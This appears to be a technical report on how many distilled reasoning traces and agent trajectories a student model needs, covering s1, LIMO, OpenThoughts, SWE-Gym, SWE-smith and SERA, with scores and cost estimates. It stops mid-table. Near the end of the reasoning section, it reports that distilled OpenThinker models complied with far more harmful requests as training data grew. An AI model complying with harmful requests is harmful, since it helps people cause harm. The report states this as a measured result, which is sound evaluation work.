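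Ye and colleagues say they started with tens of millions of mathematics problems. They gave a small model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, up to four attempts at each and removed every problem it solved. A stronger model, a 32-billion-parameter student of DeepSeek-R1, then made 32 attempts at each remaining problem. They kept only the 2,125 problems it solved one to three times.

For each of these problems, they collected several solutions from R1, from that same student, and from Alibaba's QwQ-32B. They read many solutions together to decide what made one good, then turned their conclusions into a crude scoring rule. Length counts for 30% of the score, words like "check" and "verify" for 20%, tentative words like "perhaps" for 25%, and connecting words like "therefore" for 25%. They took the best-scoring solution to each problem, then kept the 800 with the highest scores.

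The total number of model calls is hard to determine. The public collections named in the paper contain roughly 900,000 problems, far fewer than tens of millions, so most of the pool must have come from elsewhere. Running the first filter on those 900,000 problems alone would have taken at least one attempt per problem, or more than 1,100 attempts for each example kept. The second filter took at least 68,000 more, counting only the problems that survived it. If "several" solutions means at least two from each of the three models, the last step produced at least 12,750 full traces.

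By this measure, LIMO's 800 examples took far more work than s1's 1,000. But LIMO used only open-weight models, which a laboratory can run without anyone's permission. An access limit on a proprietary model would not have slowed LIMO, whereas s1 depended on such a model's interface for every trace.

Ye and colleagues also trained the student on larger public sets. Before any of this training, the student averaged 49.9% over ten tests. It averaged 78.1% after training on LIMO's 800 examples and 58.3% after training on OpenThoughts-114k, a set of 114,000 R1 traces. Training on 100,000 examples from NuminaMath, which have much shorter worked solutions, brought the average down to 32.3%. Oddly, training on OpenThoughts reportedly lowered the score on elementary-school problems from 56.7% to 39.0%. Perhaps a training setup suited to 800 examples works badly on a large set.

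They also varied the size of LIMO. They ranked all 2,125 problems by the score of each problem's best solution and took the top 400, 800, 1,200, 1,600 and 2,000.

| Examples | AIME 2024 (%) | MATH500 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.5 | 79.4 |
| 400 | 57.5 | 94.8 |
| 800 | 63.3 | 95.6 |
| 1,200 | 64.2 | 95.4 |
| 2,000 | 69.6 | 95.8 |

The first 400 examples brought most of the improvement. Ye and colleagues describe an early plateau after 800, but MATH500 scores had hardly any room left to improve. On the AIME, going from 800 to 2,000 examples added 6.3 points, slightly more than going from 400 to 800. The larger sets also contain lower-ranked solutions, so adding examples of equal quality would probably help more than these results show.

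### A thousand examples on top of what?

Ye and colleagues offer the LIMO hypothesis as an explanation. Sophisticated reasoning can emerge from very few examples, they propose, if the student already has the relevant knowledge from pretraining and the examples show in detail how to use it. They call such examples "cognitive templates". On this view, the number of examples needed depends on how complete the student's knowledge is and how good the demonstrations are, not on how hard the task is.

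LIMO tested the first condition by training two 32-billion-parameter models with the same architecture on the same 800 examples. One was LIMO's usual student. The other was Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, an older model pretrained on less mathematics and code, and of lower quality. After training, the newer model scored 63.3% on the AIME and the older one 9.2%. On MATH500, the older model reached 65.2%, below the 79.4% that the newer one scored before training on any LIMO examples.

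The 800 examples raised the newer model's AIME score by 46.8 points, but the older one's by at most 9.2. This is the clearest evidence that so few examples are enough only when they draw out ability the model already has.

The student model's size also matters. Trained on LIMO's examples, the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 scored 2.5% on the AIME, and the 72-billion-parameter version scored 68.3%.

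The hypothesis has no separate measure of whether a model's knowledge is complete enough, and infers this only from whether the model responds to 800 examples. Comparing two generations of Qwen provides a partial independent test, but the two models also differ in their post-training, and a single pair can't show where the threshold lies. Vergara-Browne and colleagues' measure, the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score, would at least let students be compared on one scale.

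Descriptions of s1 and LIMO as cheap also usually leave out Alibaba's earlier training. Before either project added its thousand traces, Alibaba had pretrained Qwen2.5 on up to 18 trillion tokens, used more than a million examples to fine-tune the version both projects started from, and applied RL. A developer budgeting for a new project can reasonably ignore that cost because Alibaba gives the model away, but that doesn't mean a reasoning model takes only a thousand examples to make.

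Some of s1's developers interpret their result much as Ye and colleagues do. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which presents s1 as its own authors' work, concludes that 1,000 examples are enough for a competitive reasoning model because the ability is already latent in the pretrained weights. That claim is about strong pretrained models, so it is unsurprising when the recipe fails on weak ones.

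### Thirty questions

Many of the comparisons above rely on the AIME, which has only 30 questions a year, so one question is worth 3.3 percentage points. Budget forcing raised s1's score from 50.0% to 56.7%, or from 15 correct answers to 17.

If a model has probability p of solving a question of this kind, the standard error of its score on n questions is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

With 30 questions and accuracy near one half, the standard error is about 9 percentage points, so a 95% interval around s1's score of 56.7% runs from roughly 39% to 74%. o1-preview's score of 44.6% falls well inside that interval. Averaging many runs on the same questions makes the score more stable, but it can't correct for an unrepresentative set of 30.

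Both projects tested Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the 2024 AIME before fine-tuning it. Muennighoff and colleagues measured 26.7% accuracy and Ye and colleagues measured 16.5%, a gap of about 10 points for the same model on the same questions.

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) studied where such differences come from in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*. They ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, which determines the model's random choices of words. Scores moved by 5 to 15 points on the small tests. Running the same model on different computing clusters changed AIME scores by up to 8 points, and changing the sampling temperature, which controls how random the word choices are, could change them by up to 15. They recommend averaging at least ten runs on a test as small as the AIME, while the second version of LIMO averages four.

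They then tested many published models again under one set of conditions. Most of the gains that other teams had reported from adding RL to small distilled models disappeared into the noise. The gains from SFT on reasoning traces survived. For the 7-billion-parameter version of s1.1, averaged over ten runs on the AIME and three on MATH500, the scores were:

| Test | Before the 1,000 traces (%) | After (%) |
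|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 12.3 | 19.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 7.3 | 21.0 |
| MATH500 | 77.1 | 80.8 |

So a thousand traces do help a smaller student, but much less, and 19% on the AIME is not competitive with o1-preview. The retest covered only the small model, so it doesn't settle how well the 32-billion-parameter results hold up. The improvement in those results also appears on tests with more questions, such as MATH500, where s1 rose from 84% to 93%. The standard error there is a little over one point, so the rise is far too large to be luck.

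Hochlehnert and colleagues also measured how often at least one of ten attempts was correct. On the 2024 AIME, that rate rose by 13.5 points for s1.1, more than twice the gain for a single attempt. If the traces had only made the model more consistent on questions it could already solve sometimes, the gain should have shrunk with more attempts. Instead, s1.1 was apparently solving questions that the model had almost never solved before training. That doesn't refute the elicitation view, because the trained model also produces much longer reasoning on each attempt, and the original model may have had the knowledge but not enough room to use it.

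### Had the student seen the test?

A model that saw the test questions in pretraining can score well without reasoning its way to the answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that this is a problem for Qwen2.5, the family that both projects built on. Earlier RL studies had found that random or even wrong rewards improved Qwen2.5's scores on MATH500 and the AIME, but seldom did the same for Meta's Llama models. The paper concludes that Qwen2.5's training on huge amounts of web text left it open to contamination from these tests, so its scores on them may be unreliable. To test models without contamination, the paper introduces a generator that produces new arithmetic problems on demand.

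s1 and LIMO both checked that their training examples didn't overlap with the tests, but those checks don't cover the text Alibaba had already collected to train Qwen. If long working makes it easier for a model to recall a solution from that text, contamination could inflate the scores in a way that looks just like elicitation. Contamination could also explain part of the gap between the two generations of Qwen, since the test questions had more chances to appear in the newer model's training data.

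Contamination can't explain everything, though. Alibaba released Qwen2.5 in September 2024, before the 2025 AIME took place in February. The first version of LIMO scored 44.6% on that contest, according to the project's own page, GAIR-NLP's *LIMO* (2025). That is 12.5 points below its score on the 2024 contest, a drop that could reflect some contamination or a harder contest. On the 2025 questions, the small s1.1 model scored nearly three times as high as the student model it was trained from, a larger gain than on the 2024 questions. If memory of old questions were the main cause, the gain should have been larger on the 2024 questions.

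LIMO also reports gains on tests assembled from recent Chinese exams to reduce the risk of contamination. On problems from the graduate school entrance exam, the score rose from 48.2% to 83.9%. Contamination therefore probably inflates the scores on older tests but doesn't account for most of the improvement.

### Is a thousand enough?

A thousand reasoning traces are enough to change how a strong model approaches mathematics and to raise its scores a great deal. There is weaker evidence that careful selection can replace more data beyond that point.

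*Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning* (2025) tested careful selection by building a set of about 1,000 R1 traces from problems similar to the hardest questions in its test, an advantage no honest developer would have. The student scored 33.6% on those questions, compared with 28.4% after training on a random 1,000. Doubling the random set to 2,000 added 7 points, more than the 5.2 gained from selection. This suggests that a developer who can get more traces should usually take them. It doesn't contradict s1, which selected for difficulty and breadth instead of similarity to a test.

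Hochlehnert and colleagues' retest supports the same conclusion. OpenThinker-7B, the same 7-billion-parameter student trained on the 114,000 traces of OpenThoughts, beat s1.1 on all six tests. On the 2024 AIME, it scored 30.5% against 19.0% for s1.1. Ye and colleagues found the opposite order at 32 billion parameters, perhaps because a smaller student needs more examples.

Differences in training length complicate these comparisons. The student in s1 went through its examples 5 times, and the one in LIMO went through them 15 times. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that, for long reasoning traces and a fixed number of training updates, many passes over a small set work better than fewer passes over a larger one, for reasons that are not well understood. This helps explain why sets as small as LIMO work. It also means that a large set can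 look worse than it is if the developer stops after one pass. The result doesn't show that a small set would still do better if both students trained for as long as was useful.

Benchmark scores can also hide how fragile a model is. *Off-Trajectory Reasoning* (2025) tested whether models can recover after someone else's misleading reasoning interrupts their own. It trained 3-billion-parameter students on the LIMO set, a similar set of 600 examples, and two sets of 8,000 to 9,000. The small sets didn't always make the students worse at recovering, but this ability varied greatly between checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). With the larger sets, it hardly varied among checkpoints with the same benchmark scores. A student this small is an unfair test of LIMO's main claim, but someone building a product would still care about that difference, which the AIME doesn't measure.

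In early 2025, a score of 57% on the AIME beat a model that OpenAI had released a few months before. Frontier models of 2026 answer nearly all of the contest's questions, so neither s1 nor LIMO comes close to them even on the kind of problem both were built for. Newer open-weight models are also much stronger starting points than Qwen2.5, and many have already had long training on reasoning traces and with RL. The first thousand traces from a frontier model may bring out little more mathematical ability in such a student, and the useful traces are likely to be those that teach it something it doesn't yet know.

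## What do more reasoning traces buy after the first thousand?

A student model's scores usually keep rising after the first thousand traces, but each further gain of the same size requires multiplying the amount of data again. A small student can gain a great deal from hundreds of thousands more traces, while a strong one gains little. Better questions or a better teacher can raise scores as much as ten times the data would.

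### A thousand traces against 800,000

When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it also released several smaller models, which it had made by fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 unreleased examples, without RL. For small models, this worked better than RL alone. *Scale or Reason?* (Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, 2025) cites DeepSeek's own comparison, in which a distilled model averaged about 72 across a set of benchmarks and its RL-only counterpart averaged about 58.

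*NaturalThoughts* (Li, Emad and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama models on 1,000 randomly chosen R1 traces, so they can be compared with DeepSeek's models of the same size. *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning* adds a retest of a pair of Qwen models, one of which is s1.1, trained on 1,000 traces.

| Student | Test | About 1,000 R1 traces (%) | DeepSeek's 800,000 examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | GPQA Diamond | 37.1 | 46.3 |
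| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH500 | 57.8 | 89.1 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | AIME 2024 | 56.3 | 64.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | GPQA Diamond | 63.5 | 65.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MATH500 | 86.3 | 94.5 |

Training on 800 times as much data raised the smallest student's MATH500 score by 31 points and the largest student's by 8. Li and colleagues' questions cover many subjects and few resemble competition problems, so their models are at a disadvantage on that test. But that probably isn't the main reason for the gap, because the 8-billion-parameter model reached only 59.4% when they trained it on s1's mathematics questions.

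### Two sets of 17,000

Sky-T1 and Bespoke-Stratos, also from January 2025, each used about 17,000 traces. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, Sky-T1's developers took theirs from QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, and used rejection sampling to choose which ones to keep. They advertised the result as an o1-preview model that anyone could train for under $450. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) reports that Bespoke-Stratos drew on the same question sources but used R1 as the teacher. Its developers had GPT-4o-mini filter out wrong solutions.

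The number of traces isn't all that matters, because Sky-T1 and Bespoke-Stratos were trained on more traces than s1 and fewer than DeepSeek's models, yet neither scores between them. When Guha and colleagues ran the 32-billion-parameter models many times on the 2024 AIME, Sky-T1 averaged 30.7% and s1 35.0%. The 7-billion-parameter Bespoke-Stratos model scored 14.3%, about the same as the 15.0% of the model it started from. The s1.1 model of that size scored 19.0% in the retest by Hochlehnert and colleagues.

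Trace length may explain part of Sky-T1's result. Its correct answers on the AIME averaged about 1,800 tokens, compared with 5,000 for s1. Bespoke-Stratos was trained on R1's long traces, so the choice of questions may have limited its performance instead. Later experiments by Guha and colleagues show that the choice of questions can make that much difference.

### One student, 100 to 20,000 traces

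*Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning* provides the clearest curve because the researchers changed only the number of traces. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the student in both s1 and LIMO, on correct R1 traces for varied mathematics problems, and gave it eight attempts at each question of the 2024 AIME. They sorted the 30 questions by how other models had done into 4 easy, 10 medium, 12 hard and 4 extremely hard.

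| Traces | All questions (%) | Medium (%) | Hard (%) | Extra traces per extra point, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.6 | 13.8 | 1.0 | |
| 100 | 8.3 | 8.8 | 0.0 | none gained |
| 200 | 31.3 | 58.8 | 3.1 | 4 |
| 500 | 45.0 | 82.5 | 11.5 | 22 |
| 1,000 | 55.7 | 93.4 | 28.4 | 47 |
| 2,000 | 59.6 | 92.5 | 38.5 | 256 |
| 5,000 | 62.9 | 91.3 | 47.9 | 909 |
| 10,000 | 66.7 | 97.5 | 52.1 | 1,316 |
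| 20,000 | 63.8 | 93.8 | 49.0 | none gained |

Training on a hundred traces made the student worse, but training on a thousand was enough for it to solve nearly all the medium questions. The topic hardly mattered, as a thousand traces from calculus, logic or geometry alone gave overall scores between 51% and 59%. The shortest traces worked less well. These results fit the view that the first thousand traces mainly elicit what the student already knows.

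Progress on the hard questions is slower because they take more steps, and one mistake can ruin the answer. If step i succeeds with probability sᵢ, independently of the others, the whole solution succeeds with probability

P = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ

The researchers split one geometry problem into four parts and gave them to s1.1, which solved them 100%, 100%, 87.5% and 37.5% of the time. The product of these rates is 33%, and s1.1 solved the full problem in 37.5% of attempts. QwQ-32B, a model of the same size that Alibaba trained with a lot of RL, solved the last part 87.5% of the time and the full problem 75% of the time.

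Much of the gain from more traces is therefore in reliability. Students trained on 1,000 traces solved 80 to 90% of all the questions at least once in 32 attempts. R1 solved 90% at least once in only 8 attempts, so the students still trailed it slightly, but by much less than on a single attempt, where R1 scored 78.8%.

The last column of the table gives the price of each point. Going from 1,000 traces to 10,000, for example, raised the score from 55.7% to 66.7%:

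(10,000 − 1,000) ÷ (66.7 − 55.7) ≈ 818 extra traces per extra point

That average hides a steady rise in the price. Between these two sizes, the scores follow a logarithmic rule closely:

score ≈ 55.7 + 11 × log₁₀(traces ÷ 1,000)

Under this rule, every tenfold increase in traces adds 11 points, so each additional point takes about 23% more traces. Gaining one point takes about 230 more traces after the first 1,000 and about 2,300 more after the first 10,000.

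The rule fails beyond that. It predicts 70% at 20,000 traces, but the student scored 63.8%. Training runs that differed only in their random seed varied by up to a few points, so the drop from 66.7% at 10,000 traces isn't evidence that more data does harm. The rule also predicts 78% at 114,000 traces, where the public model OpenThinker scored 64.2%, and 89% at a million, where OpenThinker2 scored 71.7%. Both models started from the same student, though their training sets include code and other subjects. OpenThinker2 scored 5 points higher than the student did with 10,000 traces, a gain of about one point per 200,000 additional traces.

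### What OpenThoughts changed besides the number

The OpenThinker models come from OpenThoughts, an open project that started from Bespoke-Stratos and repeatedly enlarged and rebuilt its dataset. The scores below are for the 7-billion-parameter versions, all trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems, and the scores here use problems from 2023 and 2024.

| Training set | Traces | AIME 2025 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) | LiveCodeBench (%) |
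|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 8.0 | 24.6 | 36.2 |
| Bespoke-Stratos | 17,000 | 12.7 | 31.8 | 27.4 |
| OpenThoughts | 114,000 | 25.3 | 44.1 | 38.8 |
| OpenThoughts2 | 1,000,000 | 38.7 | 47.0 | 56.3 |
| Part of OpenThoughts3 | 100,000 | 41.0 | 51.0 | 43.7 |
| OpenThoughts3 | 1,200,000 | 53.3 | 53.7 | 64.5 |

Scores rise with each version, but only partly because of the number of traces. Training on 100,000 traces from the third version gave higher AIME and GPQA scores than training on a million from the second. The effect of scale is clearer within the third version, where going from 100,000 to 1.2 million traces added 12 points on the AIME, or one for about every 89,000 traces, and 21 points in programming. GPQA rose by less than 3 points, and MATH500 had nearly leveled off, rising from 89% to 90%.

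Guha and colleagues ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments to develop the third version. In most of them, they built a set of 31,600 traces, trained the same 7-billion-parameter student model on it, and averaged the model's scores on eight tests of mathematics, code and science. The traces for one set cost about $300 through DeepSeek's API, or roughly a cent each.

The source of the questions made the largest difference. Among programming sets, the best source beat the worst by 17 points. Combining the two best sources gave an average of 41.3%, while combining the best 16 gave 36.4%, so variety did not make up for weaker questions. Choosing hard questions added 4 to 6 points over choosing at random. The researchers identified the hard questions by asking a small model to rate each one, or by the length of its answer.

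They also asked R1 for 1, 4 or 16 answers to each question, holding the total number of traces fixed. With 16 answers each, 31,600 traces need only about 2,000 different questions. On science questions without duplicates, the student averaged 36.2% with 16 answers per question and 35.0% with one. A developer who runs short of good questions can therefore enlarge the dataset by asking the same ones again. This doesn't reduce the number of calls, since every answer is a separate output from the teacher.

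Checking the answers made little difference. For mathematics, Guha and colleagues generated 63,200 traces and tried several ways of choosing half of them. Student models averaged 41.6% after training on a random half and 40.0% after training on a half that a GPT model had verified. Training on all 63,200 gave 41.9%, so doubling the data had no clear effect at this size. Checking may still help larger students. On the 114,000-trace set, it improved the 32-billion-parameter model by 2.4 points but made the smaller one 3 points worse.

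*Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* supports the same conclusion. It compares a student trained only on traces that ended in a correct answer with one trained only on traces that ended in a wrong answer. After 16 passes over the data, the second student did as well as or better than the first on most measures. The paper suggests that the wrong answers come from harder problems, where even a failed attempt is instructive.

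This helps a developer who can make only a limited number of queries, because without answer checking the acceptance rate is close to one, and 1.2 million kept traces take about 1.2 million calls to the teacher. Filtering the questions can take more calls than generating the traces. Guha and colleagues started with 3 million mathematics questions and sorted them by the length of GPT-4.1-mini's answers. At one call per question, that is more than twice the number of traces in the finished set, although all of those calls went to a cheap model.

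OpenThinker3 beat DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size by an average of 12.4 points across 12 tests, but part of that lead may come from a measurement problem. On GPQA, Guha and colleagues report a gap of 20.5 points, with DeepSeek's model scoring 33.2%. In a separate experiment with 43 runs, they measured the same model at 48.8%, which would shrink the gap to about 5 points.

### The best teacher isn't always the best model

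Guha and colleagues used R1 as the teacher until the last stage, when they compared it with QwQ-32B. R1 was the stronger model overall, leading by 9 points on GPQA and 22 on a set of Indian engineering entrance exams. But students that learned from QwQ did better, by 1.9 points on average with programming questions and 2.6 with mathematics.

Anthropic's proprietary Claude 3.7 did not produce a better student either. The researchers had it answer s1's 1,000 questions, then compared the student trained on those answers with s1, which had learned from Gemini, and s1.1, which had learned from R1.

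| Teacher for s1's questions | AIME 2024 (%) | MATH500 (%) | GPQA Diamond (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | 40.0 | 87.0 | 51.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 56.7 | 95.4 | 63.6 |

The tie on the AIME is probably due to chance. *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning* averaged eight attempts per question, and the student trained on Gemini's traces scored 35.8%, while the one trained on R1's scored 56.3%. Switching the teacher from Gemini to R1 thus added about 20 points with no additional traces, almost twice the gain from going from 1,000 traces to 10,000.

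It isn't clear what makes a good teacher, but some traces may be easier for a given student to imitate. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a selection method based on this idea, which picks the teacher's responses to which the student model already assigns the highest probability. Whatever the reason, a developer can't assume that traces from the most capable frontier model are more useful than traces from an open-weight one. Most of the results in this section come from open-weight teachers.

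More traces from a weak teacher can also add almost nothing. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* trained a 7-billion-parameter student on mathematics traces from each of two Qwen3 teachers, with 16 passes through each set. With the 8-billion-parameter teacher, increasing the set from 400 to 1,600 traces raised the student's average score from 26.1% to 35.5%. With the 0.6-billion-parameter teacher, the same increase raised it from 20.6% to 20.8%.

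### Random against selected traces

Li and colleagues tested whether s1's and LIMO's approach works outside mathematics. They had R1 answer questions from NaturalReasoning, which has 2.8 million questions on subjects from engineering to law, and trained students on random and selected subsets of the traces. For the selected subsets, they favored traces that use a variety of reasoning strategies, such as checking a result or going back to an earlier step. The table gives Llama 3.1 8B's average score on four tests (GPQA Diamond, MATH500 and two broad exams).

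| Traces | Random (%) | Selected (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.9 | |
| 1,000 | 44.7 | |
| 10,000 | 46.4 | 47.3 |
| 100,000 | 50.3 | 51.2 |
| 500,000 | 53.5 | 54.8 |

Here too, the first thousand traces brought the largest gain. A thousand randomly chosen traces worked about as well as s1's hand-picked set and better than LIMO's. But scores kept rising after that, and rose more from 10,000 to 100,000 traces than from 1,000 to 10,000. Perhaps a small student model learning many subjects still has facts and methods to learn long after it can reason at length. Llama 3.3 70B, which already knew more, gained only 1 to 5 points per test between 1,000 and 100,000 traces.

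Selection added about one point, and the best selection rule changed with the size of the set. At 10,000 traces, the best rule was to choose questions on which R1 and an ordinary Llama model disagreed, but at 500,000 this rule did worse than random selection on all four tests. As with s1, selecting for varied strategies reduces training time but not the number of calls to the teacher. Someone who has already collected 100,000 traces should generally train on most of them.

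### When are traces worth their length?

The same teacher could have given short answers instead of reasoning traces. Boizard and colleagues compared the two by having Qwen3-235B answer every prompt twice, with its reasoning mode on and off. The traces were 5 to 20 times as long as the short answers. The researchers then trained student models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on one kind or the other, using 1.3 million general prompts or 300,000 mathematical ones.

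Students trained on traces usually scored higher than students of the same size trained on short answers. On open-ended mathematics problems, a 3-billion-parameter student trained on general traces even outscored a 14-billion-parameter one trained on short answers (55.4% to 53.6%). Very small students sometimes did worse with traces. On general open-ended tasks, the smallest student scored 8.2% after training on mathematical traces, compared with 31.8% after training on short answers to the same prompts.

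With equal computing power, the result mostly reversed, because the computing power saved by not training on long traces can be used to train a larger student. On general multiple-choice questions, a 7-billion-parameter student trained on short answers matched a 3-billion-parameter student trained on traces, using a fifth of the computing power. Traces remained competitive on open-ended tasks for students with at least 7 billion parameters.

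A mixture of short answers and traces may be the best use of a limited token budget. Students that trained first on short answers and then on traces got most of the benefit of traces when only 25% of the examples were traces. If a trace is ten times as long as a short answer, such a mixture contains about a third as many tokens as the same number of traces. It would therefore help someone stay under a cap on tokens or spending, but not a cap on requests, because each example still takes the same number of requests.

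Shortening the traces themselves is riskier. Guha and colleagues took 12,000 traces averaging 11,600 tokens and removed the passages in which the teacher reconsidered its work. The student's average score fell from 51.4% to 26.3%. But Yu and colleagues cite work in which accuracy peaks at a middle length, which is longer for harder tasks and shorter for more capable students.

### Where the gains stop

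These results follow roughly the same pattern. The first few hundred to a thousand traces bring a steep gain, then each further increase in the data by the same factor adds a similar amount, until the gains eventually reach a limit.

More training data can seem to add little when the test is too easy. *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) trained student models on three-step problems and tested them on both three-step and longer problems. Going from a tenth of the training data to the full set raised accuracy from 92% to 99% on three-step problems, and from 59% to 89% on seven-step problems.

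Too few passes over a large set can also create a false plateau. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, a single pass over 51,200 traces gave an average score of 17%, while 32 passes over 1,600 traces gave 39%. The student finished only 24% of its answers within the length limit after the single pass, compared with about 89% after 32 passes.

The evidence for a limit on SFT itself is weaker. *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning* concludes that SFT levels off at about 65% on the hard AIME questions. That figure is OpenThinker2's score on 12 questions, and there are no results from a model trained on more traces to show whether the score could go higher. The student's size doesn't explain the limit, since QwQ-32B reached 71% on the same questions with the help of RL. On the four hardest questions, all the students trained on R1's traces scored close to zero,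 but R1 itself scored only 9%, so it could provide few good solutions for them to learn from.

A student model can score higher than its teacher. Guha and colleagues had R1 classify US Supreme Court opinions as conservative, liberal or neither, which it did with 74% accuracy. They had it classify each of 2,000 opinions five times and kept the 8,300 traces that agreed with the majority answer. A 7-billion-parameter student trained on these traces reached 82%, up from 27%. Ten thousand calls were enough to beat the teacher on a narrow task where voting could remove many of the teacher's mistakes.

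More traces did not fix every weakness. Guha and colleagues gave distilled models several versions of a simple puzzle that differed only in details such as the numbers. OpenThinker-32B solved some versions almost every time and another almost never, while o1-preview and o3-mini were much more consistent. The OpenThinker models also became less safe. The 7-billion-parameter student complied fully with 14.5% of a set of harmful requests before training, 36.8% after 114,000 traces and 55.5% after 1.2 million. None of the 1.2 million examples taught it to refuse, so a developer who wanted to sell the model would need more data to train it to do so.

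## How many demonstrations does an agent need?

Published training sets for agents range from 78 demonstrations to more than 100,000. Each demonstration is a trajectory, the full record of one attempt at a task. At each step, the agent runs a command or edits a file, reads the result and decides what to do next.

These numbers understate how much developers use the teacher far more than counts of reasoning traces do, because each trajectory takes many exchanges and developers usually discard failed attempts. Where the studies below give enough detail for an estimate, developers used roughly 100 to 240 exchanges for each trajectory they kept.

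### From 491 trajectories to 116,000 exchanges

Pan, Wang and colleagues (2024) give enough detail in *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* to work through the conversion. They collected 2,438 real tasks from 11 Python projects on GitHub. Each task has the project's code, a description of a problem and tests that check the solution. They had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempt the tasks, many of them several times, and kept the 491 attempts that passed the tests.

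| | Successful | Failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 491 | 5,557 | 6,048 |
| Average messages per attempt | 39.9 | 39.2 | |
| Exchanges | 9,500 | 106,100 | 115,700 |
| Tokens in the transcripts | 9 million | 96 million | 105 million |
| Input tokens processed | 89 million | 914 million | 1 billion |

The last three rows are estimates from the averages. A transcript opens with the task, then alternates between the model's messages and the results. The number of exchanges is therefore (messages − 1) ÷ 2, or about 19 per attempt, which makes 236 exchanges for each trajectory kept.

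Each request includes the transcript so far. If the transcript grows steadily to L tokens over n exchanges, the model processes roughly n × L ÷ 2 input tokens. Using average values of n and L underestimates the total, because the longest runs have both more exchanges and more text. So the teachers processed at least a billion tokens to produce a training set of 9 million tokens.

Pan and colleagues say that a frontier model usually costs $1 or more per task. At $1 per attempt, their 491 trajectories cost about $6,000, or $12 each. Their budget, rather than a shortage of tasks, limited the size of the set.

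A better teacher would have needed fewer calls. On 230 of the easier tasks, Claude solved 29.1% and GPT-4o 8.3% under the same settings, or about 3 attempts per success for Claude and 12 for GPT-4o. Success rates can be much higher with newer models and other tasks. In an experiment on command-line agents, *ZGCM-1* (2026) used a set of 22,309 trajectories, of which 15,748 (71%) had passed verification.

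The student was Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a programming model from Alibaba. Pan and colleagues tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from 12 Python projects. Training on the 491 trajectories raised its score from 7.0% to 20.6%. They also trained it on a quarter and on half of the trajectories, and the score rose with each increase, with no sign of leveling off.

Pan and colleagues used some of the failed attempts, along with successful ones and the student's own runs, to train a second model to judge whether an attempt had worked. Using this judge to choose the best of 16 attempts raised the score to 32.0%.

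### Tasks are cheap and solutions are expensive

Setting up SWE-Gym's tasks took about 200 hours of human work. In *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) created tasks with much less human work by breaking working code. They changed functions in 128 Python projects, ran each project's tests, and kept the changes that made a passing test fail. A language model then wrote a realistic bug report for each change.

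This produced 50,137 tasks for $1,360 and about 20 hours of one researcher's time. About half of the tasks came from simple programs that made changes such as deleting a loop or combining existing bugs, with no further calls to a model. The $1,360 includes bug reports for only 10,000 tasks, and writing reports for the rest would have added about $1,000. A developer can also reuse such tasks in RL without buying them again.

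Solving the tasks took more model outputs than making them. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made 17,906 attempts at 8,686 of the tasks, and 6,457 attempts succeeded. Yang and colleagues kept at most three solutions per task, because too many solutions to easy tasks made the student model perform worse. This left 5,016 solutions, which average 29 actions each. If the other attempts were as long, all the attempts together took about 520,000 exchanges, or 104 per solution kept. The failed attempts were probably longer, since some ran to the 75-step limit.

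In *SERA*, Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026) calculated an average of 35 calls per run by sampling 100 of SWE-smith's trajectories and scaling them to a maximum length of 32,000 tokens.

| Tokens in one trajectory | Number | Cost at Claude 3.7 Sonnet's prices |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated input | 749,000 | $0.22 |
| New input | 24,000 | $0.07 |
| Output | 7,700 | $0.12 |

Repeated input made up 96% of the tokens but only about half of the cost, because Anthropic charged a tenth of the normal price for it. Without that discount, one attempt would have cost about $2.40 instead of $0.41. At $0.41 each, the 17,906 attempts cost about $7,300, more than five times the cost of making all 50,000 tasks.

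Yang and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-Coder-32B from 6.8% to 40.2% on SWE-bench Verified by training it on the 5,016 trajectories. Training on 500 trajectories, mostly from the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had raised it to 28.2%. The 500 trajectories therefore added 21 points, and increasing the number to 5,016 added another 12, though part of that second gain may come from the better teacher.

### SERA's curve from 400 to 16,000

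Shen and colleagues work mainly at the Allen Institute for AI, and their SERA project removes the need for tests. The teacher works on each task twice. In the first run, it gets a randomly chosen function and a vague statement that something is wrong with it, and makes a change P₁. It then describes that change as if a developer had requested it. In the second run, it sees only the description and produces a change P₂. The share of the first change's lines that reappear in the second serves as a rough check:

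r = |P₂ ∩ P₁| ÷ |P₁|

The study trained Qwen3-32B, a newer general model from Alibaba, on different-sized sets of demonstrations from a teacher model, GLM-4.5-Air, which is an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The costs include the teacher's API calls and the training.

| Trajectories | SWE-bench Verified (%) | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24.4 | |
| 400 | 33.5 | $37 |
| 750 | 36.4 | $69 |
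| 1,500 | 38.9 | $138 |
| 3,000 | 39.7 | $275 |
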